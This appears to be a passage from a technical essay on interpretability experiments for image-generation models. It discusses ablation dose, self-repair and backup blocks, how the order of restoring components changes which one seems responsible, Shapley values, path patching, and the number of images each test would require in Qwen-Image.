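The size of the ablation matters because the experimenter often doesn't choose the dose. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's two values and Δ is the paired value minus the normal one, setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

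λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

Suppose a neuron has the value 11 for an apple and 9 for a banana. Replacing 11 with the average, 10, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives 2 × 10 / (−2) = −10, which is on the banana side and ten times as far from the average as the banana's own value. Besides any harm from the unnatural value, such a large dose would make a small counterweight look like a powerful backup. The straight line holds only between −1 and +1, so it can't predict how powerful the backup would look.

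### Does this happen in image generators?

Nobody appears to have measured self-repair in an image generator. Li and Wang's results show that damage is not additive across layers, but not whether Layer 2 changes its output when Layer 0 is missing. Ahmad and colleagues tested only true-or-false answers and name completion, and leave open whether their law applies to generative tasks.

One way to test whether block B compensates for the loss of block A is to remove A while holding B's output at its value in the intact network. If the apple still appears when B can change but disappears when B is held fixed, B was compensating. If the apple appears in both cases, B's ordinary contribution was already enough. Gong and colleagues ran this test on their backup heads, and holding them fixed sharply reduced the preference for the correct name.

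At each denoising step, B's fixed value should come from an extra pass of the current latent through the undamaged network, not from a separate apple run.

Rushing and Nanda's definition of repair could also apply to image generation. For a given latent, subtracting the network's prediction under the banana prompt from its prediction under the apple prompt gives a direction from banana to apple. An experimenter could calculate how far a block's output directly moves the prediction in that direction, then remove the block and measure how far the prediction moves back. The difference between these two distances would be the repair within a single step. Any recovery after that step would come from the sampler's later passes, which have no counterpart in these language-model experiments.

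### Why the order matters

Redundancy also affects experiments that change a growing number of components. Suppose that block A now adds two units of apple content, B and C add one each, and the network needs three units to draw an apple. An experimenter restores the blocks one at a time in a run where all three are missing:

| Order of restoring | Block that brings the apple back |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
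| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

With an all-or-nothing score, B seems to be responsible in the order A, B, C, although A contributes twice as much.

The same order shows that A and B are sufficient, but not that they are the only blocks that matter, since A and C would have worked just as well. In the order B, C, A, all three blocks are in place when the apple appears, but one of them was unnecessary. The set of heads that turned Qwen-Image's apple into a banana, about 18% of the total, could likewise contain many unnecessary heads, and other sets could work without them.

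The order in which Park and colleagues weakened attention heads mattered when they removed a sofa in SDXL, and also in Stable Diffusion v1.4. In v1.4, the look of copper disappeared from an object after they weakened the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads instead, it remained visible until they had weakened 71.

They also compared their ranking with three random orders. For each order, they weakened progressively more heads and plotted how well the pictures still matched the concept, then did the same in reverse order and measured the area between the two curves. A meaningful ranking should give a large area, while random orders should average about zero. For animals, the ranking gave 8.1 and the random orders gave 3.0, 0.2 and −2.9. For materials, one random order reached 5.9, close to the ranking's 6.6, so a single random order is a poor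 control.

### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, removes the dependence on a single order by averaging over all of them. If v(S) is the score when only the components in S are in place, component i's value is the average of

v(S with i) − v(S)

over every possible order, where S contains the components that come before i. In the example with three blocks, A brings the apple back in four of the six orders, so its value is 4/6, while B and C get 1/6 each. The values always add up to the whole effect.

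In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) studied a face-generating GAN, an older kind of image generator that makes a picture in one pass. They removed many combinations of its 1,987 filters to estimate how much each filter contributed to each pixel, measured as a Shapley value. Filters in the first layer contributed to large facial features, and those in later layers to edges and textures.

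A low value doesn't mean a component is useless. Dixit and colleagues also ranked the 256 "experts", or interchangeable subnetworks, in a language model. Removing the 70 with the lowest values reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics problems by 14%, about as much as removing one of the most important experts.

Averaging also hides the distinction in the two-block example between redundant blocks and blocks that depend on each other. A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2 whether either one is enough or the network needs both. Shapley values divide the credit fairly, but only interactions can distinguish the two cases.

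Many of the combinations also remove about half of the network. In a diffusion transformer, this would usually produce noise, and we would learn little about apples by averaging such pictures. Replacing activations with those from a banana run, instead of deleting them, should keep more pictures coherent.

### What the remedies cost

These are the numbers of pictures that each test would need in Qwen-Image, for one prompt pair and one noise sample, if each patch covers all denoising steps:

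| Test | For 60 blocks | For 1,440 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Change each component alone | 60 | 1,440 |
| Change every pair | 1,770 | 1,036,080 |
| Change each component with and without a suspected set in place | about 120 | about 2,880 |
| Average over 100 random orders | 6,000 | 144,000 |
| Patch every path from an earlier component to a later one | 1,770 | 1,019,520 |

At ten seconds per picture, testing every pair of blocks takes about five hours, and testing every pair of heads takes about four months. Gong and colleagues' method of removing a suspected set first is by far the fastest way to look for backups, but the experimenter has to suspect the right set.

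With 1,770 pairs, about 88 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the threshold has to be stricter. Each interaction is also noisy because it combines four measurements (the intact score, the two single removals and the joint removal). Li and Wang's interval was 14 points wide with about 1,000 prompts, and halving its width would take about four times as many prompts.

A hundred random orders may not be enough either. If 60 blocks share the credit equally and the score is all-or-nothing, each block's value is 1/60, or 1.7%. The standard error after 100 orders is about 1.3%, almost as large as the value. A continuous score would help, because every block that moves the picture towards an apple would get some credit in every order.

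Path patching is the best way to find out how two components are related. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can change what block B receives from block A without changing what the other blocks receive. If x is B's normal input, and a(apple) and a(banana) are what A adds in the two runs, B receives

x − a(apple) + a(banana).

If B adds more apple content once A's signal is gone, it is responding to that loss, either as a backup for A or because it normally offsets part of A's signal. If B adds less, it was passing A's signal on. If B's contribution doesn't change, the two blocks contribute separately.

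Running both corrupting and restoring patches doubles the computation for any row in the table, but it is worthwhile because each direction misses the cases that the other finds. Colour, shape, layout, coherence and the kind of object can all be scored from the same set of pictures, and Li and Wang needed both colour and shape to find the stage in Layer 2.

For Qwen-Image, I would start with the same ten groups of six blocks as in the scan over denoising steps. These have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so for one prompt pair and one noise sample, an experimenter could copy banana activations into every combination in under three hours. This gives the exact Shapley value of each group and every interaction between groups, including those that involve three or more. Redundancy within a group can't hide the group's effect, because each patch replaces all six blocks together. Twenty prompt pairs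 with five noise samples each would take about twelve days, or twice that with patches in both directions. The experimenter could then split up only the groups that matter.
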